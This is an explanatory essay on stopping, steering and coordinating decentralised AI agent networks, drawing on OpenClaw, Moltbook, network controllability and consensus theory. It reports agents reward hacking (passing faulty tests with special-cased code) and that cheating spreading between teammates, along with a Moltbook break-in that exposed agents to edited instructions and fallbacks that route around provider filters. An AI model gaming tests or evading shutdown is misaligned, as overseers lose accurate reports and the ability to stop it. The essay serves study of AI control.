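# Controlling AI systems and coalitions that have no single point of control

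## What does it mean for an AI system to have no single point of control?

A single point of control is one party or component that can stop or redirect a whole system alone. A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers has one, because the company can shut it down for every user at once. Some AI systems have parts that run on many people's computers or belong to rival companies, and no single person or company can stop the whole system. How controllable such a system is depends on who would have to act to stop it, and on whether the effort would still succeed if a few of them refused.

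That in turn depends on what the system consists of. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Many developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so users of these hosted models never hold a copy. Other models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Training or running either kind takes compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. An AI agent combines a model with software tools so that it can act towards a goal over many steps. For example, it can read a mailbox, run a program, check the result and choose what to do next. The agent software can run on a home computer while the model runs in a data centre on another continent.

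### Baran's three networks

The usual vocabulary for systems without a centre comes from Cold War research on communications networks. Paul Baran, an engineer at the American research institute RAND, wanted several hundred stations to be able to keep communicating after an enemy attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) distinguished three layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects through one hub, and destroying the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network joins several of these hub-and-station networks into a larger one. It does not always depend on a single point, but losing a few hubs can still disable it. In a distributed network, the stations form a mesh, each with links to several neighbours, so if one route is broken, a message can take another.

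Everyday speech uses "decentralised" for both decentralised networks and meshes, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop the network. A decentralised network in the strict sense has a few hubs worth finding, while a mesh has none.

Baran simulated attacks on a mesh of 324 stations and measured the share of stations that survived and stayed in contact with the largest surviving group. Even under very heavy attack, a mesh with about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect every station lost almost no stations beyond those the attack destroyed. Past a certain level of damage, though, the network deteriorated fast, so a distributed layout can withstand heavy damage but can still fail.

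This measure does not fully carry over to AI. Baran counted a station as lost once it had no contact with the main group, which is reasonable for a telephone system, whose purpose is contact. But an AI agent that loses contact with other agents may continue its own work, so cutting the links between agents ends their joint work but may not affect what they do individually.

It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of control. Stopping a system means ending its activity, which requires reaching every part that could continue without the others. Steering it means changing the direction of its activity, and changing what the parts read may be enough to do this. Coordinating means getting separate parties to act together, which requires agreement and gives no party power over another. A party can have one of these kinds of control and entirely lack another.

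### The layers of dependence

A running AI system depends on several layers of networks, whereas Baran drew one network at a time. A different set of people can withdraw each layer.

| Layer | What the system needs | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the trained model | The developer, for a hosted model; each holder of a copy, for an open-weight model |
| Computers | Machines for the model and for the agent software | Owners of the machines, cloud companies, data centres |
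| Money and accounts | Payment for computing; logins for models, email and other services | Whoever pays, banks and payment firms, the services themselves |
| Communication channels | Websites, messaging services and connections that carry instructions | Site operators, hosting companies, network operators |
| People | Someone to install, instruct, repair and pay | Those people, or an employer or court with authority over them |

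The layers can have different shapes. Ten thousand agents on ten thousand home computers form a distributed system in the computer layer. But if they all query one company's hosted model, they form a star in the layer of weights, with that company as the hub.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Something close to this arrangement existed in early 2026. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released a free AI agent program in November 2025, first called Clawdbot and later OpenClaw. It gave a language model lasting memory, tools and the ability to talk with its owner through messaging apps. The program ran continuously on the owner's machine or, as The Indian Express' *No humans allowed* explains, on a rented cloud server. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the number of running copies at more than 135,000 in early April. Steinberger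 had left for a job at OpenAI seven weeks earlier, and the project was due to pass to a foundation. The code was public, other developers had copied it about 47,700 times on the software site GitHub, and the agents could keep running without him.

OpenClaw therefore had no centre in the computer layer, but agents that joined Moltbook were told to fetch instructions regularly from a single website. Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where agents post and humans watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a separate project. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes its architecture as technically independent of OpenClaw's, so closing the forum would not shut down the agents. Owners signed up their agents by sending them a link to an instruction file. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reproduced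 part of that file two days after the launch. It told the agent to add a recurring task: every four hours or more, fetch a second file from moltbook.com "and follow it". In early February the interval was cut to 30 minutes.

Tens of thousands of privately owned agents were therefore following instructions from one web address. Willison said everyone had to hope that the site's owner stayed honest and that nobody broke into it. A security notice on ClawHub, the registry where OpenClaw users share add-ons, also warned that the operator could change the agents' behaviour by editing the files.

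The break-in risk turned out to be real within a day. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers found a key in the site's publicly visible code that let anyone read and change the entire database. The database held login credentials for 1.5 million registered agents. Anyone who found the key could have taken over any account or edited any post, including posts that thousands of agents would then read. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact on the night of 31 January. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site also went offline for a time and reset every agent's key, which only someone who controls all the accounts could do. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the forum.

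*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined how far agents obeyed Moltbook's instruction files by comparing 41 archived versions of the files with 1.3 million posts from about 120,000 agents. It measured activity before and after six changes made to the files between late January and early March. After new limits on agents in their first 24 hours took effect on 8 February, the average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4. Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 when the operator rewrote the recurring checklist around 1 March and added a line against posting merely because time had passed. Gentler advice, such as a recommendation to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

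Some of the 48% fall in March may have been attrition, since agents had been dropping away after daily activity peaked on 11 February. The study also had only four days of data after the rewrite and no comparison group of agents on the old checklist. The February result is firmer because it compares new agents with other new agents, and the drop appears in what the rule restricted. The operator could change the whole population's behavior through one website, but did not always get the result it intended. A change on 25 February added a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became visible, and loosened the rules on following other accounts. Posts rose by 160%, and the share of cryptocurrency content in the main forum went from 15% to 53%.

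The agents' flattering tone and their near-identical descriptions of themselves as helpful assistants persisted through all six changes to the files. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these traits to the underlying models. If they are right, the model developers were also steering the agents, in ways the forum's operator could not control.

It is harder to establish which developers these were because, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, each agent's configuration is stored on its owner's machine, where Moltbook cannot see it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile. Of those, 89% named Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic. The sample is perhaps 1,600 agents, and nobody checks what they write in their profiles, so it would be rash to infer market share from it. Lin, Chang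 and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, list Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as the main models on the forum. Together the two studies suggest that a few developers supplied most of the models, that Claude was probably the most common, and that at least one of the main families, Llama, had published weights.

A provider can change the terms on which many agents operate without their owners' consent, as Anthropic did in 2026. A single OpenClaw agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at list prices, while its owner paid at most $200 a month for a Claude subscription. From 4 April 2026, Anthropic no longer let subscribers run OpenClaw on the flat fee. They could still use Claude by paying for what the agent consumed, and some reported costs 10 to 50 times higher than before. Anthropic partly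 relented in May. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that subscribers would receive a monthly credit for outside agent tools. The dispute was about money, and Anthropic never tried to shut the agents down, but the change affected a large part of the agent population.

The owners could change supplier. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, published the guide *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) a week before the new terms took effect. It told owners they could switch to an open-weight model, either on somebody else's servers or on their own hardware. The guide is evidence that owners could move, but it doesn't show how many did. Running a model on their own hardware was also expensive. OpenClaw's documentation page *Local models* recommended about $30,000 of equipment for comfortable use and warned that a single ordinary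 graphics card would handle only lighter work, and slowly. It advised owners who ran a local model to keep hosted models configured as a backup.

Under that backup arrangement, an owner could list several models in order of preference, and the program turned to the next when the first failed. So if one provider refused, the program might automatically switch to another provider, or to a local model, without a human deciding. According to the documentation, local models lack the filters that providers run on their own servers. Cutting off an agent's access to one provider can therefore make the agent harder to control if it switches to a local model.

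Smith argued in *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* that OpenClaw ended central control, because with 100,000 rogue copies on private machines there would be "no CEO to call". But Smith conceded that a central switch still existed as long as the agents relied on hosted models. That concession describes early 2026 more accurately than the title does, except that there were several switches, controlled by competing companies, and a determined owner with $30,000 could avoid all of them.

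Appealing to the owners would have been slow. Their number is in doubt, but on either available count there were more of them than any authority could telephone in a day. Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents on 31 January, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run to 9 March, found 106,916 linked owner accounts, nearly all with exactly one agent. The two teams counted different things. The Wiz figure includes every registration, and at that time anyone could register millions of agents with a short script.

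### Minimal cut sets

Reliability engineering calls the list of those who must act a minimal cut set. It is a group of components or parties whose removal or refusal halts the whole system. The group has no spare members, so the system keeps running if any one of them continues to take part. A system may have several minimal cut sets, and they may differ in size.

Moltbook's operator was a minimal cut set of one for the forum. The company that hosted its database was probably another, at least until the operator could move the data elsewhere. The OpenClaw agents themselves depended on thousands of parties and had no cut set that small. One of their cut sets contained all the owners, and another contained every provider of a usable hosted model together with every person who ran a model at home.

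Two extreme structures show how much this matters. Suppose someone tries once to stop each of a system's n parts, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. If the system needs every part, stopping any one of them halts it, and the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If any single part can carry on alone, as with independent copies of a program, every attempt must succeed, and the chance is pⁿ. For 100 parts, the results are as follows.

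| Chance of stopping each part | System that needs all 100 parts | System in which any 1 of 100 copies suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | practically 0 |
| 90% | practically 100% | 0.003% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | practically 100% | 99.0% |

Even a weak effort will probably work against the first structure. Against the second, an effort that removes each part with 99% probability has about a 37% chance of removing all 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Complete removal is even less likely with more parts. The same 99% success rate applied to 135,000 running agents would leave about 1,350 of them. How much the survivors matter depends on the activity. A forum with 1,350 agents would be sparse, but where software can copy itself, or people can copy it, one survivor may be enough for regrowth, the return of the activity after some of its parts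 are removed.

Baran wanted the second structure, a network that an enemy could disable only by "destroying n of n stations". Real systems often fall between the two structures. If a group needs 60 of its 100 members to function, any 41 of them form a minimal cut set. The sharp breaks in Baran's curves reflect a similar threshold.

The 37% figure also assumes that each copy is stopped or missed independently of the others. Baran's *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) made the same point about defending a network, where extra elements improve survival exponentially only if threats strike each one more or less separately. Copies that share a weakness, such as a common password or model provider, may all be stopped or all survive. In the extreme case, the chance of stopping all 100 is 99%, the same as for one. If instead every attempt misses exactly one copy, chosen at random, each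 copy still has a 99% chance of being stopped, but the chance of stopping all of them is zero. As well as counting copies, a controller therefore has to check each layer for something they share, because a shared dependence can reduce a cut set from thousands of elements to one.

Four kinds of AI system call for this analysis. The first is agent networks, whose parts are running agents. They include the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026, and might come to include self-funding agents, which earn and spend the money for their own computing. The second is open-weight models, whose parts are downloaded copies, so control depends on reaching the people who hold them. The third is decentralised training, in which computers at many sites or with many owners train one model over ordinary internet connections. The size of the cut set then depends on how many participants the run can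 lose before it fails. The fourth is coalitions of rival developers, where the aim is to keep a joint action going rather than to end it. A pacing agreement, a commitment among AI developers to slow or pause the development of more capable models, may need every member, in which case each member alone is a minimal cut set.

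## Can a network be steered by influencing a few of its members?

A controller must reach almost every member to stop a system of independent parts, but may need to reach far fewer to steer it, because members that influence one another can pass a change along. The number needed depends on whether the controller wants to direct each member separately or only to move them all the same way, and on whether the members already lean in that direction.

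### Driver nodes

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, turned the question into a calculation. They described each member of a network, or node, by a number that changes over time, such as the traffic through a router. A link from one node to another means that the first affects how fast the second changes. In symbols,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of all N nodes, and the matrix A holds the strength of every link. An outside controller sends the signals u, and B records which nodes receive them. The network is controllable if suitable signals can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The nodes that need separate signals for this are called driver nodes.

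Nobody can measure every link strength in a large network, so Liu and colleagues used structural controllability, an idea from 1970s control engineering that needs only a map of which links exist. If a network can be controlled with one set of link strengths, it can be controlled with almost any other set on the same map. The exceptions occur only when the strengths happen to satisfy an exact mathematical relationship.

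To find the drivers, choose as many links as possible so that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. This is a maximum matching. Any node that a chosen link points to can get its signal from the node before it, and every other node needs a signal from outside. If the maximum matching contains |M*| links, the smallest possible number of drivers is

N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

A chain of five nodes, A → B → C → D → E, needs 5 − 4 = 1 driver, A, because all four links fit in the matching. A hub that points to four followers needs 5 − 1 = 4 drivers, the hub and any three followers, because all four links start at the hub and the matching can hold only one of them. The 1 in the formula covers cases such as a ring, where every node is matched but the controller still needs a node to act on.

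On its own, the hub can move its followers together but cannot set each one independently, because they all receive the same signal. If the signal affects one follower twice as strongly as another, the first will always move twice as far.

Liu and colleagues calculated the number of drivers needed in 37 real networks. In four gene-regulation networks, 75% to 97% of the nodes had to be drivers. The share was 82% in a map of American corporate ownership and 55% to 58% in three peer-to-peer internet networks. One or two drivers were enough for each of four networks of people inside organisations, which had 34 to 77 members. The researchers had expected roughly the opposite, since gene networks exist to control cells and people tend to resist control.

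Density explains much of the difference. One of the organisational networks had 2,228 links among 77 people, while the ownership network had fewer links than nodes. Rewiring each network at random, while keeping every node's number of incoming and outgoing links, hardly changed the number of drivers. For large random networks, the predicted share of drivers is about e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, counting both directions. With ten links per node, that is about 0.7%.

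The drivers also tended not to be hubs. A node with many incoming links will probably have one of them in the matching, so it needs no outside signal. A node with many outgoing links can still be matched to only one follower, so its other followers often need outside signals. Whether a controller should therefore ignore the best-connected members and concentrate on obscure ones depends heavily on the assumptions behind the equation.

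### How much the assumptions matter

In the basic equation, a node that nothing influences keeps its state indefinitely. Most real nodes drift back towards a resting level, as when an unstimulated neuron calms down or a protein degrades. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) showed that adding this drift amounts to drawing a link from each node to itself. Those self-links form a matching of N links, so the formula gives one driver for any network. Cowan and colleagues thought this answer was mathematically correct but useless in practice, and took it as a reason to doubt the whole approach.

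"One driver" can also mislead, because a driver here means a separate signal, and one signal may have to go to many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives the extreme case, where the controller must deliver a single signal to every node.

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) reports that when nodes drift on their own, fewer of them need to be controlled directly, but only if they drift at different rates. If all the rates are equal, the number is the same as with no drift. AI agents that run on the same model probably resemble the equal-rate case, since they are likely to react to a message in similar ways. Moltbook's operator was in the position of a hub. It could shift thousands of agents together by editing one file, but it could not use that file to steer each agent separately.

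The answer changes again if a node can send a different message along each link, as an AI agent can when it writes to others individually. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* models this case by assigning the changing states to the links. In this model, the drivers are mostly nodes with more outgoing than incoming links, and hubs are more likely than other nodes to be drivers.

A controller may need only to bring all the nodes to the same state, which takes less than full control. Pinning control, a related method from the study of flocking and synchronisation, applies a corrective signal to a few nodes, and their links pull the others towards that state. Because it doesn't set each node's state separately, it can work through the hub alone in the five-node star.

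| Assumption or aim | Chain of five | Hub with four followers |
|---|---|---|
| Full control; nodes keep their state when left alone | 1 | 4 |
| Full control; all nodes drift back at the same rate | 1 | 4 |
| Full control; nodes drift back at different rates | 1 | 1 |
| Full control of the links; a node can send each neighbour a different message | 1 | 1 |
| Pinning; all nodes should reach the same state | 1 | 1 |

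None of these counts includes effort, because the definition of controllability puts no limit on how strong a signal may be. Liu and Barabási measure effort by adding up the squared signal over the time allowed, T. With a single driver and a short deadline, the effort needed for the hardest changes scales as T^(−θ), with θ much larger than 1. If θ were 10, halving the deadline would multiply the effort by about 1,000. A network can therefore be controllable through one node in theory but require far more effort than any real controller could supply.

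The equation is also linear, so doubling a signal doubles its effect, whereas real networks often have thresholds. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested how much this difference matters in 43 networks of plants and their pollinators. In a simulation, they let each ecosystem collapse, held one pollinator species at a healthy level, and measured how readily the other species recovered. Species with many partners were generally the most useful to support, but the linear theory favoured species with few. The two rankings agreed closely in only one of the 43 networks. In a yeast gene network, the linear theory selected some genes as drivers more than 80% of the time, yet holding any of those genes active could not restore the system.

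The ecosystem test suggests that someone trying to tip a whole network from one condition to another should start with the hubs. It does not refute the theorem, because its goal was narrower than full control. The theory also requires a fixed and accurate map of the network, but among AI agents a new link appears whenever one agent reads another's work. Driver nodes therefore help explain why moving members together is easier than directing them separately, but they are a poor guide to which agents to approach.

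### Committed minorities

Experiments on groups don't need a map of the network. Researchers plant a few members with a fixed aim and measure how many it takes to sway the rest.

In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, Couzin, Krause, Franks and Levin (2005) simulated animal groups that a few members could steer. Each animal stayed near its neighbours and aligned with them, and a few informed animals also had a preferred direction. The others could not tell which ones were informed. The larger the group, the smaller the share of informed animals it needed to travel accurately in that direction. However, the uninformed majority had no preferred direction, so it did not resist being led.

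In experiments by Centola and colleagues (2018), people in groups earned rewards for agreeing with a partner on a name. Once a group shared a name, planted members insisted on a different one, and the group tended to adopt it when the planted members made up about 25% of the group. That figure comes from one kind of experiment, but theoretical models put the threshold anywhere from 10% to 40%. Studies of real societies have proposed values from 0.3%, for some changes in language and social life, to 40%, for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

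In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models. In each step, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the instructions never mentioned a wider population. Groups of 24 agents still converged on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 also converged.

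When the only choices were the letters Q and M, individual agents showed no statistically clear preference at the start. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. A slight asymmetry in how agents reacted to their first successes and failures grew as they played one another, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the groups' bias toward M.

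The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The number of these agents needed to overturn the convention varied enormously.

| Model (group size) | To overturn the letter the group favours | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (48) | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B (24) | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24) | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
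| Llama 2 70B (24) | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M even when no agent insisted on M. Among Llama 2 agents, a majority of two thirds had to insist on Q before the rest gave up M.

These models are now old, each setting had ten runs or fewer, and nothing was at stake in the choice of a letter, so the exact percentages will not apply to current agents. The differences between them are still informative because they come from the same game with the same rewards. There is no general tipping point for AI agents, and anyone who wants to steer a population through a minority would first have to find out which way its model is biased. A developer might measure this by running groups of its own agents, but an outsider who does not know which models a network contains could hardly do so.

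### One agent's cheating

Agents in the letter game were rewarded for matching their partners, but agents that work together on software can influence one another without such a reward. Vaid studied how cheating spreads among these agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing each design and analysis in writing beforehand.

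The cheating was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

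Vaid traced the gap between the 44% starting rate and the 7% rate for lone agents to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore start the cheating without planting a cheater.

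Not every model copied the cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This does not establish a lasting difference between developers. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with earlier models, when Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A teammate's cheat could lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how, and the evidence points to both. When the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents copying the code fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A controller who marks a cheat as rejected still leaves working instructions where other agents can read them.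 Vaid did not test whether deleting the entry would help.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheater's influence could spread. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and could see the previous code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted correct code. Where these honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

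The planted cheater was one agent in 256, or 0.4%, far below the thresholds in the letter game for any settled convention. But it may not have caused all the cheating. Every network had a planted cheater, so there was no network without one for comparison, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest agents fail may also have led some to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. Most agents in the networks were still honest after three rounds, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem.

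### Does good behaviour spread as easily?

In these experiments, cheating spread by example alone, but honest agents restrained it only when they spoke up. In teams that saw an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 18. A message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference, so honest agents had the advantage in open discussion.

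Warnings worked better before the record marked the cheat as accepted, when 20% of warned agents cheated, compared with 82% afterward. They also had to appear in the chat, since an honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect. Repeating the warning helped. With one cheater in view and no acceptance label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the 256-agent networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Those warnings came from 64 honest agents, a quarter of the network, against one planted cheater. Vaid did not test whether fewer would have been enough.

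However, the test favoured cheating, because cheating was the only way to pass and an agent that copied honest work was copying a failure. Testing whether bad behaviour generally spreads more easily than good behaviour would require a task that honest agents can also pass. The results of the letter game, where neither option was better, suggest that the models' leanings and the rewards matter more than whether people would call the behaviour good or bad.

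Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret, because agents choose what they look at. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour spreading among OpenAI agents through a message board in 2026, but cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training agents to work under other agents may teach them to copy their peers, including misbehaving ones. If so, developers could reduce this copying through training, though the agents might then work together less well.

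Replacing the agents may undo much of the influence. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. Restarting agents and clearing what they read is therefore a promising way to steer a group back, but it requires access to both the agents and the record. In a network of privately owned agents, the operator of a shared site could clear the record, but each owner would have to restart their own agents.

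## Can independent parties agree to stop without a leader?

Each owner can restart their own agent without asking anyone, but the agent may pick up the old behaviour again if the agents around it still show it, so what one owner achieves depends on what the others do. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) described coordination as managing dependencies of this kind between activities. A hundred people who each want to switch off a separate program have no such dependencies to manage and only need to hear that they should do it. Stopping is harder to arrange when doing it alone achieves nothing or leaves the owner worse off.

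People solve many such problems without orders. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed what happens when people face the same choice repeatedly. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, and would be just as content to keep to the left if everyone else did. The language models that settled on the letter M had formed a convention in roughly this sense.

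Focal points and conventions work when the parties want to match one another's choices. A date or a published danger threshold could serve as a focal point for when to stop. But some parties, such as rival AI developers, might prefer to carry on, and a focal point gives them no reason to stop.

### Why messages cannot guarantee joint action

Parties who all want to stop together may still be unable to guarantee that they will, because they may lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

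Halpern and Moses (1990) use a puzzle in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* to show how common knowledge differs from everyone knowing the same thing. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. When he asks again, both answer yes, because each has realised that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked this out.

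In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. B receives it and sends a confirmation, because A does not know that the message arrived. A will not attack without the confirmation, and B cannot be sure that it arrived, so A must confirm the confirmation. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but its sender does not know whether it arrived.

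No exchange of messages solves the problem. Suppose a plan guarantees a joint attack using the fewest delivered messages possible. It needs at least one, because generals who have received no messages have no plan to attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest possible. So the only plans under which a general never attacks alone are those in which nobody ever attacks.

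What the parties can guarantee depends on how reliable their messages are.

| Messages between the parties | Strongest guarantee available |
|---|---|
| Some may never arrive | None, not even that the second party will eventually follow the first |
| All arrive, but with no time limit | The others will eventually follow |
| All arrive within a known time window | Everyone acts within that window of one another |
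| All arrive after exactly the same known delay | Everyone acts at the same moment |

The first row does not rule out a very high chance of joint action. Suppose A will attack at dawn whatever happens and sends five messengers, each with a 90% chance of getting through. B attacks if any of them arrives. A then attacks alone only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the messengers fail independently.

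This is good enough for most attempts to stop a system, because a data centre that shuts down a minute after another has still shut down. The impossibility result matters only to parties who refuse to act without certainty, or who would suffer badly from acting alone for even a short time. Strictly, it applies even to people in one room, since they never grasp an announcement at exactly the same instant.

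The result also assumes that the generals stay put if no message arrives, but parties who want to stop can choose a different default. Halpern and Moses note that with a shared clock, everyone knows at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without any message. Parties who have met and agreed to stop at five therefore don't need to contact one another again. They could also agree to stop at five unless a renewal arrives. If the renewal is lost, one party might stop while the others continue, but no party could be left running because an order to stop was lost.

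### Agreement when members fail or lie

Larger groups also have to cope with members that stop responding. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) considered computers that must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time, so nobody can tell a dead computer from a slow one. They proved that if even one computer may die without warning, any procedure for reaching agreement can run forever without deciding. The proof starts from a state in which both values are still possible and shows that some order of deliveries can keep both possible forever, though such an order may be very rare. Fischer and colleagues suggested either relying on realistic limits on delays or accepting a procedure that decides with probability 1 instead of in every conceivable case.

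Lying members do more damage than silent ones, because a liar can tell half the group that it voted to stop and the other half that it voted to continue. If there is no limit on message delays, a group that must tolerate f liars needs at least 3f + 1 members. All f liars may refuse to answer, so in a group of n members, the quorum (the number that must agree before the group can act) can be at most n − f. Two quorums of that size may share as few as n − 2f members. If all the shared members were liars, one quorum could decide to stop while the other decided to continue. The overlap must therefore be larger than f, so n must be larger than 3f.

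With ten members, the group can tolerate three liars and needs a quorum of seven. Any two quorums share at least four members, so at least one shared member is honest and will not back two contradictory decisions. With nine members and three liars, the quorum would be six, and two quorums might share only the three liars, who could back contradictory decisions.

| Members | Liars the group can tolerate | Votes needed to act | Refusals that halt the group |
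|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 |

The last column shows how members can use this protection to stop the system. If 100 equal members need 67 votes to proceed, any 34 can stop the system by refusing, because only 66 remain. Those 34 are a minimal cut set, and they don't need the consent of the other 66. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026 also invented HOLD and VETO rules. However, 34 malicious members can halt the group just as easily.

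Suppose a group of 100 needs 67 members to keep operating, so it halts if 34 stop. If someone asks all 100 to stop and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least 34 agree is more than 99.9%. If each has only a 25% chance of agreeing, that falls to about 3%. If each member can carry on alone, persuading half of them still leaves 50 running. A persuader therefore needs to know whether the members depend on a quorum before deciding how many to approach.

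### Four blockchains that stopped or changed course

Blockchains offer a practical test because they are meant to run without a leader. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and extend in batches called blocks. On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add blocks by doing computing work. Many miners join pools, whose operators choose the software. If two versions of the chain appear, the software follows the valid one that took the most computing work. Adding a block doesn't require a minimum number of miners to agree, so a minority can keep extending its own version.

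On 11 March 2013, Bitcoin split by accident. Version 0.8 of the software accepted an unusually large block that many computers running older versions rejected. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) estimates that about 60% of mining power was on the new branch. Old software would never accept that branch, however long it grew, but new software would accept the old branch if it became longer. The quickest way to reunite the network was therefore for miners to go back to the older version, even though many users were seeing a warning that they might need to upgrade.

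Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reconstructs the response from the developers' public chat. One developer recognised the split at 23:06. At 23:43 the operator of BTC Guild, a pool with 20% to 30% of all mining power, offered to tip the balance single-handedly, and by 23:45 the leading developers had agreed to go back to the old branch. BTC Guild and a second pool, Slush, then switched, at considerable cost to themselves. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork*, the old branch pulled ahead for good about six hours after the split began.

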